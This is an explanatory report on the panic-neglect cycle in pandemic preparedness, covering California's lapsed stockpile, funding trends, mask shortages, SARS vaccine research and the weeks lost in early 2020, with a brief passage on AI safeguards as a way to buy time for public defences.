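# Complacency and wasted warnings in preparing for catastrophes

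## What counts as a wasted warning?

People often learn of a catastrophe some time before it fully reaches them, and they often fail to use that time. California is one example. In 2006, when health officials feared that H5N1 bird flu would start a human pandemic, the state bought respirators, ventilators and three 200-bed tent hospitals, which cost $18 million according to the *Los Angeles Times*, in *State purchases 3 mobile hospitals*. The pandemic did not come. In 2011, when the state faced a large deficit, a new governor cut the $1.7 million a year for storing and maintaining the hospitals, as listed in the California Governor's Budget, under *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011). When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, some of the masks the state released from its reserve had expired, as KFF Health News reported in *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close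 Eye*.

Whether this counts as a wasted warning depends on what sort of time California had, why the preparations lapsed, and what the state could have had in place by 2020.

### Two kinds of time

A warning period is the time between a credible sign of a danger and the arrival of its full harm. California's lasted about fourteen years, but nobody in 2011 knew whether the next pandemic was one year away or forty. Officials had planned for influenza, and the pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus. The ventilators and masks in the reserve were useful against both, but the flu antivirals were useful only against influenza. How much of a warning a society can use therefore depends partly on how broadly it prepares.

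Bought time is a delay in harm that someone creates on purpose, for example by closing a border or restricting access to an AI model. The danger is usually already present, and the people who impose the delay know, or ought to know, that it will end. They also accept some harm in exchange. Ashley Fox, a health policy scholar at the University at Albany, wrote on the blog *Duck of Minerva* during the first lockdowns in 2020 that flattening the curve of infections would buy time and help hospitals cope, but would also deepen and prolong the economic downturn.

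Idleness is harder to excuse when gaining the time to prepare required a sacrifice. A government that does nothing during a quiet decade loses a chance to prepare. If it shuts schools for two months to gain time and then prepares nothing, pupils lose schooling as well, although the delay may still have been worthwhile if it spared people harm in the meantime.

### Withdrawal, misreading and changed behaviour

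The panic-neglect cycle is a surge of spending and attention during a scare, followed by cuts to the funding, staff, stockpiles and maintenance that protection depends on once the scare passes. This can happen without anyone believing anything false. A Californian legislator in 2011 could have thought a flu pandemic just as likely as in 2006 and still have voted to spend the money elsewhere.

"Panic" may also be too strong a word. Julie Gerberding, then an executive at the drug company Merck, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019) that the cycle need not involve panic. She said it generally begins with a period of intense focus, investment and planning, which then gives way to inattention. By that account, a sensible response to a scare can still be the first half of the cycle.

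In the preparedness paradox, people mistakenly conclude that successful prevention was unnecessary because they see little harm. Fox's example is SARS, a coronavirus that emerged in China in 2002 and killed nearly 800 people before health workers contained it. SARS was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Fox suggests that the memory of it gave policymakers false comfort in 2020 because they overlooked how much effort had gone into stopping it. She adds that effort was only part of the reason it was stopped, since SARS also spread less easily than COVID-19. The paradox is hard to argue with in practice because people can't see the harm that prevention avoided or how much of the outcome was due to luck. People still dispute on these grounds whether the computer repairs before the year 2000 were necessary.

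California's mobile hospitals do not fit this pattern, because the state had no success to misread when it withdrew the money. The hospitals had sat in storage, and nobody could have credited them with stopping bird flu.

Risk compensation happens while the protection is still in place. People behave less cautiously because they feel protected, which offsets some of the protection. A driver with better brakes might follow the car in front more closely. He may have an accurate idea of past accidents, but he now takes on more danger. The levee effect is a related pattern on the scale of a town, in which flood protection encourages building behind it, so a rare failure does more damage.

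These are separate mechanisms, but one can set off another. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020), a commentary by the health policy researcher Gavin Yamey and colleagues, cites 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Most followed a decision to withdraw funding once the disease appeared to be under control, so the misreading came before the cuts. The mechanisms also need different remedies. A budget that legislators cannot easily cut would help against the panic-neglect cycle, but it would not stop people building houses on a flood plain.

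### Where "panic and neglect" comes from

Olga Jonas, an economic adviser at the World Bank, described the pattern before it had its present name. She wrote in *Pandemic Risk* (2013) that global concern about pandemics escalated between 2005 and 2008 and then dropped rapidly, especially after the H1N1 flu of 2009 proved less disruptive than many ordinary flu seasons. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca (2016) proposed the term "fear-apathy cycle", which Fox later took up. According to Abhas Jha's article for the World Bank, disaster specialists had a blunter label, NIMTOF ("not in my term of office"), which implies that the cause is the electoral calendar more than the public's memory.

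Several sources used the words "panic" and "neglect" together in 2017, most of them close to the World Bank. That spring the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the Skoll World Forum in Oxford that the pattern every time is "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". According to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*, he complained that 15 donors had been interested in the Bank's new emergency fund for pandemics when he first raised it, but only two remained.

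*From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, the report of the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness (2017), came out in May. The World Bank had set up the group the previous November under Peter Sands, a former chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered. In his preface, Sands described how complacency sets in as memories of the last outbreak's havoc fade. Social scientists would call this a fall in salience, meaning that the danger becomes less present in the minds of the public and decision-makers. He also came close to stating the preparedness paradox when he observed that sustained funding is difficult "since the mark of success is that nothing happens". Kim repeated the phrase at the launch, as reported in the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

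Yamey, Schäferhoff and colleagues (2017) brought the idea into a medical journal, *The Lancet Global Health*, the same year. *Financing of international collective action for epidemic and pandemic preparedness* opens with the claim that the global response has typically followed "cycles of panic followed by neglect", and adds that the world was then in a phase of neglect. Three years later, in the Brookings commentary, Yamey and his co-authors credited the phrase to Sands.

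Sands probably did more than anyone to spread the phrase, but it is less clear whether he coined it. Kim, who was involved in the same World Bank effort, had used it in public before the working group reported, and someone else may well have used it earlier. By February 2020, the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was using it in speeches as a familiar expression.

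### A test for wasted time

A society has wasted a stretch of time if it could have become better prepared during it but didn't.

Readiness here means what people can put to use when the harm arrives. California's original standard required the supplier to keep the hospitals ready to be fully operational within 72 hours. In *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), an opinion piece in the *Los Angeles Times*, state Assembly member Bonnie Lowenthal wrote that if the upkeep stopped, staff would need so long to test and recalibrate the instruments and replace old medicines that the hospitals would be "as good as useless" in a disaster. The tents would still exist and still appear in an inventory. So the test has to measure readiness at the end of the period, because what was bought at the beginning can decay long before anyone needs it.

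Comparing what people did with what was possible avoids blaming those who had too little time. Two weeks' notice is not enough to develop a vaccine, so failing to produce one in that time doesn't count as wasting the warning. The comparison also identifies progress that was far too slow. A country that opens one new laboratory in ten years is better prepared than before, but if it could have opened twenty, it wasted most of the decade.

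By this test California wasted a good part of its warning period, but not all of it, because the mobile hospitals were still of some use. ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California*, published by an information service of the US health department, describes how officials broke up the three hospitals during COVID-19 and distributed the parts. Struggling hospitals each received between three and six tents, which at times nearly doubled the space in their emergency departments. This was more than the state had before 2006, but less than it would have had if it had kept paying for the mobile hospitals' upkeep.

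The weak point of the test is measuring readiness. Governments and international bodies score countries on their laboratories, plans and surveillance systems. But according to *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, studies have found no association between measures of preparedness and how countries fared. A score that rose between the start and the end is therefore weak evidence that a country used its time well. Exercises and performance in smaller emergencies are probably better guides. Where the full harm has not yet arrived, the test can give only a provisional result.

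### Why low spending does not prove waste

Spending is much easier to measure than readiness, but a budget that rises during a scare and falls afterwards does not prove that the warning was wasted. The danger may have been smaller than people said, so the cut may have been right.

Jonas assumes a 1 percent chance each year of a severe flu pandemic costing about $3 trillion, which gives an expected loss of about $30 billion a year. If that is correct, the chance of getting through fourteen years without such a pandemic is about 87 percent. Such a stretch is therefore likely even if the warnings were accurate. It is also likely if they were exaggerated, so it does little to show which is true.

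Estimates of what is at stake also differ. The World Bank's announcement of the working group's report put the annual cost of moderately severe to severe pandemics at about $570 billion, about nineteen times Jonas's figure. Part of the gap probably comes from what each estimate counts, but someone deciding how much preparation is enough would reach very different answers from the two. Jonas treats the 2009 pandemic as mild, while Fox points to later evidence that its toll had been underestimated.

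Money has other uses, and some save lives with more certainty. Sands himself made this point at the National Academies workshop. An Ebola outbreak then under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed more than 500 people and drawn enormous attention, while malaria had killed 20,000 people there over the same period. Officials who put malaria first were not obviously being complacent. Lance Williams, one of the journalists who investigated California's lost reserve, says in the Center for Public Integrity's *Lance Williams details California's loss of COVID-19 medical supplies* that the state had a $26 billion deficit in 2011. The deficit makes the cut easier to understand but does not make it wise, given how little the upkeep cost compared with the original purchase.

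Some preparations would also have achieved little even if they had been kept up. In 2020 the US Army Corps of Engineers hired contractors to build emergency field hospitals around the country, but most closed without treating a single COVID-19 patient (KPBS, *U.S. Field Hospitals Stand Down, Most Without Treating Any COVID-19 Patients*, 2020). California spent nearly $200 million on alternate care sites that helped little in its worst surge because ordinary hospitals expanded their capacity much further than planners had expected (Associated Press, *California learns costly pandemic lesson about hospitals*, 2021). Together with the ASPR TRACIE account, this suggests that extra space was most useful next to a working hospital, where patients in the tents could use its services. It therefore can't be assumed that three free-standing hospitals would have rescued the state in 2020.

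The opposite error is to treat any unused preparation as a waste of money. Howard Backer, who directed the state's emergency medical services, compared the reserve to "an insurance policy" in an interview with ABC7 News. A homeowner whose house does not burn down has not wasted the premium. A fair judgment depends on whether the preparation was a reasonable purchase given what people knew when they made it or gave it up. A falling budget is therefore not enough to support a charge of waste, which also requires a danger that was credible at the time and an affordable measure that would have helped.

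### Safeguards and public defences in AI

Much of the current protection against AI misuse comes from the companies that build the models. A safeguard is a measure by an AI developer that stops or limits misuse of a model. The model may refuse a dangerous request, or the company may monitor how customers use it or restrict access to its strongest systems. Public defences are protections outside the model and its developer, such as patched software, disease surveillance and DNA-order screening, in which firms that make synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences.

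Safeguards can give others time to build public defences before dangerous capabilities spread. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first demonstration of an AI capability and its wide availability. It is unclear whether safeguards that keep harm out of sight also weaken the pressure to build those defences, so that governments act only after a warning shot. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action.

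## What happened to pandemic funding and stockpiles after each scare?

Each pandemic scare since 2003 brought new funding, most of which was gone within a few years. Emergency funds ran out, inflation reduced the value of regular grants, and masks expired in warehouses because nobody paid to replace them. But a few agencies founded during a scare have kept their budgets for years, and some US budgets settled above their pre-COVID-19 levels.

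### Emergency money and regular grants

The response to SARS was small by later standards. In 2003 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases raised the money it set aside for studying the disease from at most $5 million a year to $51 million, according to Quartz. H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, led Congress to approve some $6 billion in emergency funds in 2005 and 2006. Congress then approved more than $7 billion for H1N1 in 2009 and about $5.4 billion for Ebola at the end of 2014. When Congress was slow to pay for a response to the Zika virus in 2016, the White House used more than $500 million of unspent money meant for the aftermath of Ebola.

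Between emergencies, American states rely on two regular federal grants. The Public Health Emergency Preparedness programme pays state and local health departments for laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency staff. The Hospital Preparedness Program pays for hospitals and other providers to plan and train together. Both began in response to the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, so the state grants were at their highest before SARS appeared.

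No single source covers the whole period. Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts* gives the early peaks and the 2016 figures. The 2013 and 2015 figures come from award announcements, one from the US health department (HHS) and one carried by Infection Control Today. The department's preparedness office, ASPR, gives a hospital figure for 2020. The 2024 figures come from GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit for Congress. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) lists the sums in the 2026 budget law. Amounts converted to 2024 dollars use the US consumer price index and are rounded to the nearest $10 million.

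| Fiscal year | State and local grants | In 2024 dollars | Hospital grants | In 2024 dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940M | $1,640M | – | – | Homeland Security Today |
| 2004 | – | – | $515M | $860M | Homeland Security Today |
| 2013 | $584M | $790M | $332M | $450M | HHS |
| 2015 | $611M | $810M | $228.5M | $300M | Infection Control Today |
| 2016 | $651M | $850M | $255M | $330M | Homeland Security Today |
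| 2020 | – | – | $248.5M | $300M | ASPR |
| 2024 | $654M | $650M | $240M | $240M | GAO |
| 2026 | $735M | – | $307M | – | McKillop and colleagues |

State and local grants fell by 30 percent in cash terms between 2002 and 2024, and by 60 percent after inflation. The cash figure has hardly changed since 2016, so nearly all of the real decline since then is due to inflation. Hospital grants fell by more than half in cash terms and by about 70 percent after inflation. The apparent rise in 2026 is probably not real, because the last row shows what Congress appropriated and the row above it shows what the agencies awarded. McKillop and colleagues describe the 2026 funding as roughly level.

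One of the sharper cuts came in July 2014, when Ebola was already spreading in West Africa. The health department announced $840 million for the two programmes together, $76 million less than the year before, and hospitals lost the most, according to Relias Media's *Federal funding drops for hospital disaster preparedness*. Less than three months later, doctors in Dallas diagnosed the first Ebola case in the United States.

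The scares barely show up in the table because Congress funded the responses separately. In 2020 ASPR had $248.5 million for its regular health care readiness programmes and another $526 million in emergency money for COVID-19. A hospital can buy ventilators with a one-off payment, but a health department that uses one to hire an epidemiologist will struggle to keep her after the money runs out. In California, yearly allocations from the two programmes to the state and nearly all its counties fell from $81 million in 2010 to $65 million in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials long warned funding cuts would leave California vulnerable to pandemic* (2020).

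It is harder to tell how much readiness the country lost along with the money. HHS has defined 19 capabilities that states and health care systems should have, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen, but GAO found that the department does not collect or analyse information on whether those capabilities are in place.

Foreign aid went through a milder version of the cycle. In the Brookings commentary, Yamey and his co-authors estimated what donors spent on "global functions", meaning health work that benefits many countries at once, such as vaccine research and pandemic preparedness. Spending on these functions rose from $5.9 billion in 2013 to $7.3 billion in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic, then slipped to $7.0 billion in 2017. Their share of all health aid fell more steeply, from 29 to 24 percent, which Yamey and his co-authors take as evidence of panic followed by neglect. But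 most of that fall came from growth in other kinds of health aid, and donors were still spending $1.1 billion more on global functions than before Ebola. Because the category is broad, spending on preparedness itself could have fallen more sharply than the total.

### The backlash after H1N1

After the H1N1 pandemic of 2009, many people decided that governments had prepared too much. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths, far fewer than planners had feared, and rich countries were left with large amounts of unused vaccine. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that some experts behind WHO's guidance on flu drugs had taken money from companies that made those drugs.

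Some of this criticism of WHO was fair. In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, faulted how WHO had handled conflicts of interest, though it found no evidence that companies had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. The review also warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe flu pandemic, but this warning got much less attention than the complaints about overreaction.

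The low death count also misled people, because laboratories tested only a small share of patients. Dawood and colleagues (2012), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that the H1N1 pandemic killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. An ordinary flu season can kill as many, but mostly old people, whereas about 80 percent of those who died in the pandemic were under 65.

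The toll was modest mainly because the virus turned out to be mild for most people. In most countries the vaccine arrived too late to have prevented much of the harm, so the episode fits the preparedness paradox poorly. Critics misread a near miss, mistaking good luck for proof that the danger had been invented.

WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million for 2012–13 to $228 million for 2014–15, and the cut took effect just as Ebola began to spread in Guinea. The backlash may have contributed to the cut, but the financial crisis and donors' growing interest in chronic diseases probably mattered more.

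### Three mask stockpiles

Besides the mobile hospitals, California's reserve held 50 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 percent of fine particles), 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds, according to the *Los Angeles Times* investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020). The state spent more than $200 million to build the reserve. The cuts of 2011 saved at most $5.8 million a year from a budget of $129 billion, or about 4.5 cents in every $1,000. Legislators of both parties agreed to drop the hospitals' upkeep.

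California then gave most of the equipment to hospitals and health agencies. When COVID-19 arrived, the reserve still held 21 million expired respirators, according to Capital & Main's *Pandemic Nation*.

The $5.8 million figure, now the standard example of false economy, probably understates the cost of staying ready. N95s keep for about five years, so California would have had to replace its 50 million masks twice before 2020. At a normal pre-pandemic price of 50 cents to a dollar each, the masks alone would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The state would have needed perhaps two or three times the sum it saved, still a tiny part of its budget.

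In 2009 and 2010 the federal government sent out about 85 million N95 respirators from the Strategic National Stockpile, its reserve of drugs and equipment for emergencies, and it never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s, while HHS estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic. By the beginning of April the government had shipped 11.6 million respirators, and officials admitted that the reserve was nearly empty.

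Former officials told the news organisation ProPublica in 2020 that the people who ran the stockpile had a limited budget and chose to put drugs and vaccines against threats such as anthrax and smallpox ahead of masks. There was a case for this, since anyone could buy an N95 in a hardware shop, whereas no company will stock smallpox vaccine for ordinary customers. That reasoning failed in 2020 because every country tried to buy masks at the same moment, and many of the factories were in China, where the outbreak had started. Replacing the 85 million masks would have helped hospitals through the first weeks, but the country would still have run short, because that many masks would have covered only about 2 percent of the estimated need.

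France is the clearest case of a backlash followed by a shortage. In 2009 the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, and fewer than 6 million people took one. The government cancelled 50 million doses, two parliamentary inquiries followed, and Bachelot became a national symbol of excessive caution. At that time the state owned about a billion surgical masks and several hundred million FFP2 masks, the European equivalent of the N95. At the start of 2020 it had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no FFP2s.

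The dates only partly support the view of many French commentators that the mockery of Bachelot led to the empty warehouses. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for protecting their own staff, and it stopped replacing the state's FFP2 masks as they expired. But the state still had more than 700 million surgical masks in 2017. Most of those no longer counted as usable after laboratory tests in 2018 showed that old masks did not meet the standard. Health officials then ordered far fewer replacements than the billion masks a group of experts had recommended. A French Senate inquiry in December 2020 put much of the blame on those later decisions. The memory of 2009 may have made officials reluctant to ask for money, but some of the worst choices, on quality control and purchasing, came nearly a decade later.

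In all three places the original purchase was easy to fund and the replacement was not. A governor can stand in front of a new mobile hospital, as Arnold Schwarzenegger did in California, but replacing old masks in a warehouse gives officials little to show the public.

### Stalled research on SARS

Research money followed the outbreaks too. In *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2021) used published papers to identify National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants that supported research on ten vaccine technologies and on vaccines against particular viruses. The NIH is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. The ten technologies received $17.2 billion between 2000 and 2019. Funding for vaccines against coronaviruses, Ebola and Zika rose after each outbreak and then fell rapidly.

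The number of grant-funded papers on coronaviruses dropped steeply after 2015, even though WHO named them as a pandemic risk in 2016. Not all of this drop was due to complacency. Researchers can't test whether a vaccine prevents a disease that nobody is catching, and they did not know which strain would come next. Papers can also appear up to three years after a grant, so counting papers underestimates the most recent funding. That lag could distort the last year or two of the data, but it could not explain a decline that began in 2015.

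Scientists adapted their work to the available funding. Jairam Lingappa, who had studied SARS at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Quartz that he moved to HIV research partly because SARS funding was likely to run out as the threat receded. Lisa Gralinski of the University of North Carolina recalled that in the ten years between SARS and MERS, a related coronavirus that emerged in 2012, researchers had to present their coronavirus work as part of something broader to win grants. Funding rose again with COVID-19. *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic* counts $4.2 billion in NIH grants for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, about forty times as much per year as the $51 million of 2003.

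Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, who run a vaccine centre at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, developed a SARS vaccine with NIH support. It used the same kind of technology as the hepatitis B vaccine, in which cells grow a harmless protein from the virus, and it protected laboratory animals. By the time the team had manufactured the vaccine and it was ready for human trials, SARS was no longer spreading anywhere, and neither governments nor companies would fund the trials. In his testimony to Congress, *Beyond Coronaviruses*, Hotez (2020) explained, "No one wants to invest in a product designed NOT to be used." Texas Monthly (2020) reported that at least 20,000 doses were in a freezer when COVID-19 began.

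Hotez told Congress that "a few million dollars" for trials and stockpiling could have saved between $10 billion and $100 billion, a return of between 10,000 and 100,000 to one. His ratio is correct only if the investment was $1 million, and it leaves out the risk of failure. Kiszewski and colleagues cite a failure rate of up to 94 percent for vaccines entering development. The Texas vaccine was also designed for a different virus. Hotez said the two were about 80 percent similar, and his team was still studying whether the vaccine would work against the new one.

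The vaccine would also have faced a faster competitor. Moderna was already preparing to test an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for making a viral protein instead of the protein itself, and this newer method overtook the older one (The Texas Tribune, 2021). The Texas group's COVID-19 vaccine, Corbevax, was first authorised in India at the end of 2021, a year after the first mRNA vaccines.

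Still, an early trial of the SARS vaccine would have been worth a few million dollars even if the vaccine had never reached the market. Two experimental MERS vaccines went through first-stage human trials before that outbreak faded, and Kiszewski and colleagues credit them with helping COVID-19 vaccines of the same type move faster in 2020. A SARS trial would have shown whether the vaccine was safe in people and what dose they needed, and the Texas team could have started from those results.

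### Did COVID-19 break the cycle?

Even COVID-19, which killed millions of people and shut down much of the world economy, did not end the panic-neglect cycle in vaccine research. *Trends in funding for coronavirus vaccine research and development* (Fleming, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers $6.7 billion in grants from governments and foundations between 2020 and 2025. Just over half of the money went to grants that began in 2020. Grants beginning in 2025 came to $35 million. The United States had given nearly $2.5 billion by the end of 2023, but it gave only about $6 million in 2025, none of it for vaccines meant to protect against many coronaviruses at once.

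Those broader vaccines are the most likely to help against the next coronavirus. New grants for them peaked at $199 million in 2022 and fell to about $26 million in 2025. Funding for mpox vaccines also rose and then fell, from $169 million in 2023 to $32 million in 2025.

These figures make the collapse look somewhat worse than it was. Fleming and colleagues assign the whole value of a grant to the year it starts, so a five-year project that began in 2022 adds nothing to their total for 2025, even if its laboratory is still spending the money. They also leave out spending by companies. However, they do not subtract grants that the US government cancelled in 2025, which makes the decline look smaller. They acknowledge that some of the decline makes sense, because existing vaccines still prevent severe illness and manufacturers can now design an mRNA vaccine for a new virus quickly.

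American preparedness budgets held up better. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the CDC's core budget stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has stayed near that higher level since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. The Strategic National Stockpile received $1 billion in 2026, compared with about $600 million a year just before the pandemic. Inflation has offset some of these gains.

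The Trump administration has tried to cut pandemic funding much more than Congress would allow. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, most of it for disease surveillance and laboratories. The department said it would no longer spend money on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". Courts blocked the move in the states that sued. The president's 2026 budget then proposed cutting CDC funding by about half, but Congress rejected most of that cut.

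An agency can lose capacity while its budget stays the same. According to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026), the CDC had about 3,600 fewer staff in May 2026 than in the autumn of 2024, a loss of 28 percent. The organisation campaigns for more public health spending, but the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* found a similar fall of 26.7 percent by February. For 2027 the administration has asked for $5.5 billion for the CDC's core programmes. Trust for America's Health puts the proposed cut at 31 percent, after allowing for money that would move with programmes to other agencies.

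The United States cut funding for pandemic vaccines while another possible pandemic virus was spreading. In March 2024 veterinarians found H5N1 in dairy cattle in Texas and Kansas, and it later infected more than a thousand American herds and about 70 people. The first known death in the United States was in January 2025. The Biden administration, in its last days that month, promised Moderna $590 million to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu. HHS cancelled the contract in May, and in August it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The CDC ended its emergency response to H5N1 in July because human cases had become rare.

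HHS still put about $500 million into a pandemic vaccine project based on inactivated whole viruses, a much older method. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect too poorly against respiratory infections. The older method is well proven but slower. Kiszewski and colleagues found that mRNA vaccines entered testing months earlier than conventional ones in 2020, because manufacturers could use standard processes and did not have to grow and purify a new virus.

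Officials who single out mRNA contracts for cancellation are thinking a great deal about the last pandemic and object to how scientists and governments handled it, so forgetfulness doesn't explain these decisions very well. The cancellations are more like the backlash after H1N1 than the quiet lapse of California's maintenance contracts. They may also be harder to reverse, since reminding people of the danger will not persuade those who believe the response did the damage.

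States repeated the pattern of buying supplies in a crisis and cutting back later. Crosscut (2024) reported that Washington State bought $364 million of protective equipment in the first year of the pandemic, much of it without competitive bids, and later threw supplies away. It spent more than sixty times what California had saved each year by giving up its reserve. California rebuilt its stockpile after COVID-19, then cut funding for protective equipment by a third when it faced another deficit, according to KFF Health News.

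### New agreements and less money abroad

In 2022 a group of governments set up the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to help poorer countries pay for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that those countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in outside funding.

In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement but left the hardest part to an annex. Under the proposed terms, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO, donating at least half of that. Poorer countries wanted firm guarantees because they had waited so long for COVID-19 vaccines. The agreement could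 not open for signature until countries adopted the annex, and it would need 60 ratifications to take effect.

The United States took no part in it. President Trump gave notice of withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. The administration also closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had paid for outbreak surveillance and response in dozens of countries, and moved its remaining work to the State Department. These decisions removed far more money than the Pandemic Fund holds.

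The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that WHO and the World Bank created after the Ebola epidemic, warned in September 2019 that the world was not ready for a fast-moving respiratory virus. In *A Fragile State of Preparedness* (2023), written before the American cuts, the board judged that the world was still not ready and that some of the capacity built during COVID-19 was already declining.

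### What survived, and whether some cuts were right

Some scares have produced lasting institutions. Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) in 2006, during the bird flu alarm, to pay for vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. It has survived every lull since and received $1.1 billion in 2026. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which governments and foundations launched in 2017 after Ebola, funds vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. When HHS dropped Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine, CEPI agreed to put up to about $54 million into a late-stage trial. That is less than a tenth of the cancelled award, but the Texas team had no such body to turn to after SARS. BARDA still offers less protection than its budget suggests, because the mRNA projects that HHS ended in 2025 were BARDA's own.

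Some researchers think that complaints of neglect rest on exaggerated risks. REPPARE, a group at the University of Leeds that re-examines the case for pandemic preparedness, reviewed the evidence that WHO, the World Bank and the G20 had cited for a growing threat. *Rational Policy Over Panic* (2024) argues that the rise in recorded outbreaks partly reflects better testing and reporting, and that the number may have fallen since about 2010. It adds that outbreaks other than COVID-19 have killed few people in recent decades compared with tuberculosis or malaria, similar to Sands's comparison of Ebola with malaria. REPPARE receives funding from the Brownstone Institute, an American organisation founded to oppose lockdowns, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them.

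The point about testing is a good one, because a laboratory that can identify a virus in an afternoon will find outbreaks that doctors in 1980 would have recorded as fevers of unknown cause, or not recorded at all. Leaving out COVID-19 is harder to defend. Most of the harm from pandemics comes from a few very large ones, so an average that excludes the largest recent case is a poor guide to what to expect. Even a modest yearly chance of a very bad outbreak is enough reason to prepare, whether or not outbreaks are becoming more common.

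REPPARE's argument about costs is stronger. WHO and the World Bank estimate that full preparedness would cost about $31 billion a year. Jonas estimated the expected loss from a severe flu pandemic at about $30 billion a year, so on her figures the full programme would have to prevent all of that loss just to roughly break even. If the World Bank's later figure of $570 billion is right, preventing about one-eighteenth of the damage would be enough. Nobody knows which estimate is closer, so a finance minister who declines to fund the full programme is not necessarily being complacent.

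This uncertainty matters much less for the cheaper items. It was reasonable to stop paying for vaccines against the original COVID-19 strain once the virus had changed. It would also have been reasonable for California to keep 20 million masks instead of 50 million and rotate them through its hospitals before they expired. Letting nearly all its masks expire is much harder to justify, because even on Jonas's lower estimate, the yearly cost of fresh masks was tiny compared with the expected loss.

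## Who used the time that COVID-19 restrictions bought?

Dozens of governments tried to delay the same virus at about the same time, so it is possible to compare how they used the delay. Most governments in Europe and the Americas gained weeks or months. Hong Kong, New Zealand, Singapore, Australia and mainland China kept deaths very low for well over a year, until vaccines were available. Yet in March 2022 Hong Kong had one of the highest daily death rates reported anywhere during the pandemic, and most of the dead were unvaccinated old people.

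### The lost weeks of early 2020

Governments had a clear warning by the end of January 2020. On 20 January Chinese health experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading from person to person, and three days later the authorities locked down Wuhan. On 30 January the head of WHO declared an international public health emergency, the highest alert he could issue. Countries outside China had reported 98 cases by then. By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, 118,000 cases had been reported worldwide.

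These six weeks were a warning period for most countries, and the people of Wuhan probably gave them some of that time by staying indoors. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), called February 2020 "a lost month". WHO had set up the panel under former national leaders Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia. The panel said governments failed to act because most did not grasp the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed cheaper than acting while the danger was uncertain. The lost month was mainly a failure to act on a new warning, unlike the fading attention that followed SARS. Neither of the panel's reasons has much to do with past success making people feel safe.

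The panel also compared 28 countries. Those that acted early to buy time and used it to learn from what was working in Wuhan fared much better than those that waited. But the panel chose many of the countries for their very good or very bad results, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be worldwide. Some of the best performers had rebuilt their outbreak systems after SARS and had less to do in February.

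It is fairly clear that the British government could have used those weeks to build a system of widespread testing, tracing and isolation. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January, but the country had no such system for several months, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, which reported on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026). In March officials gave up testing and tracing in the community because they lacked tests, equipment and laboratory capacity.

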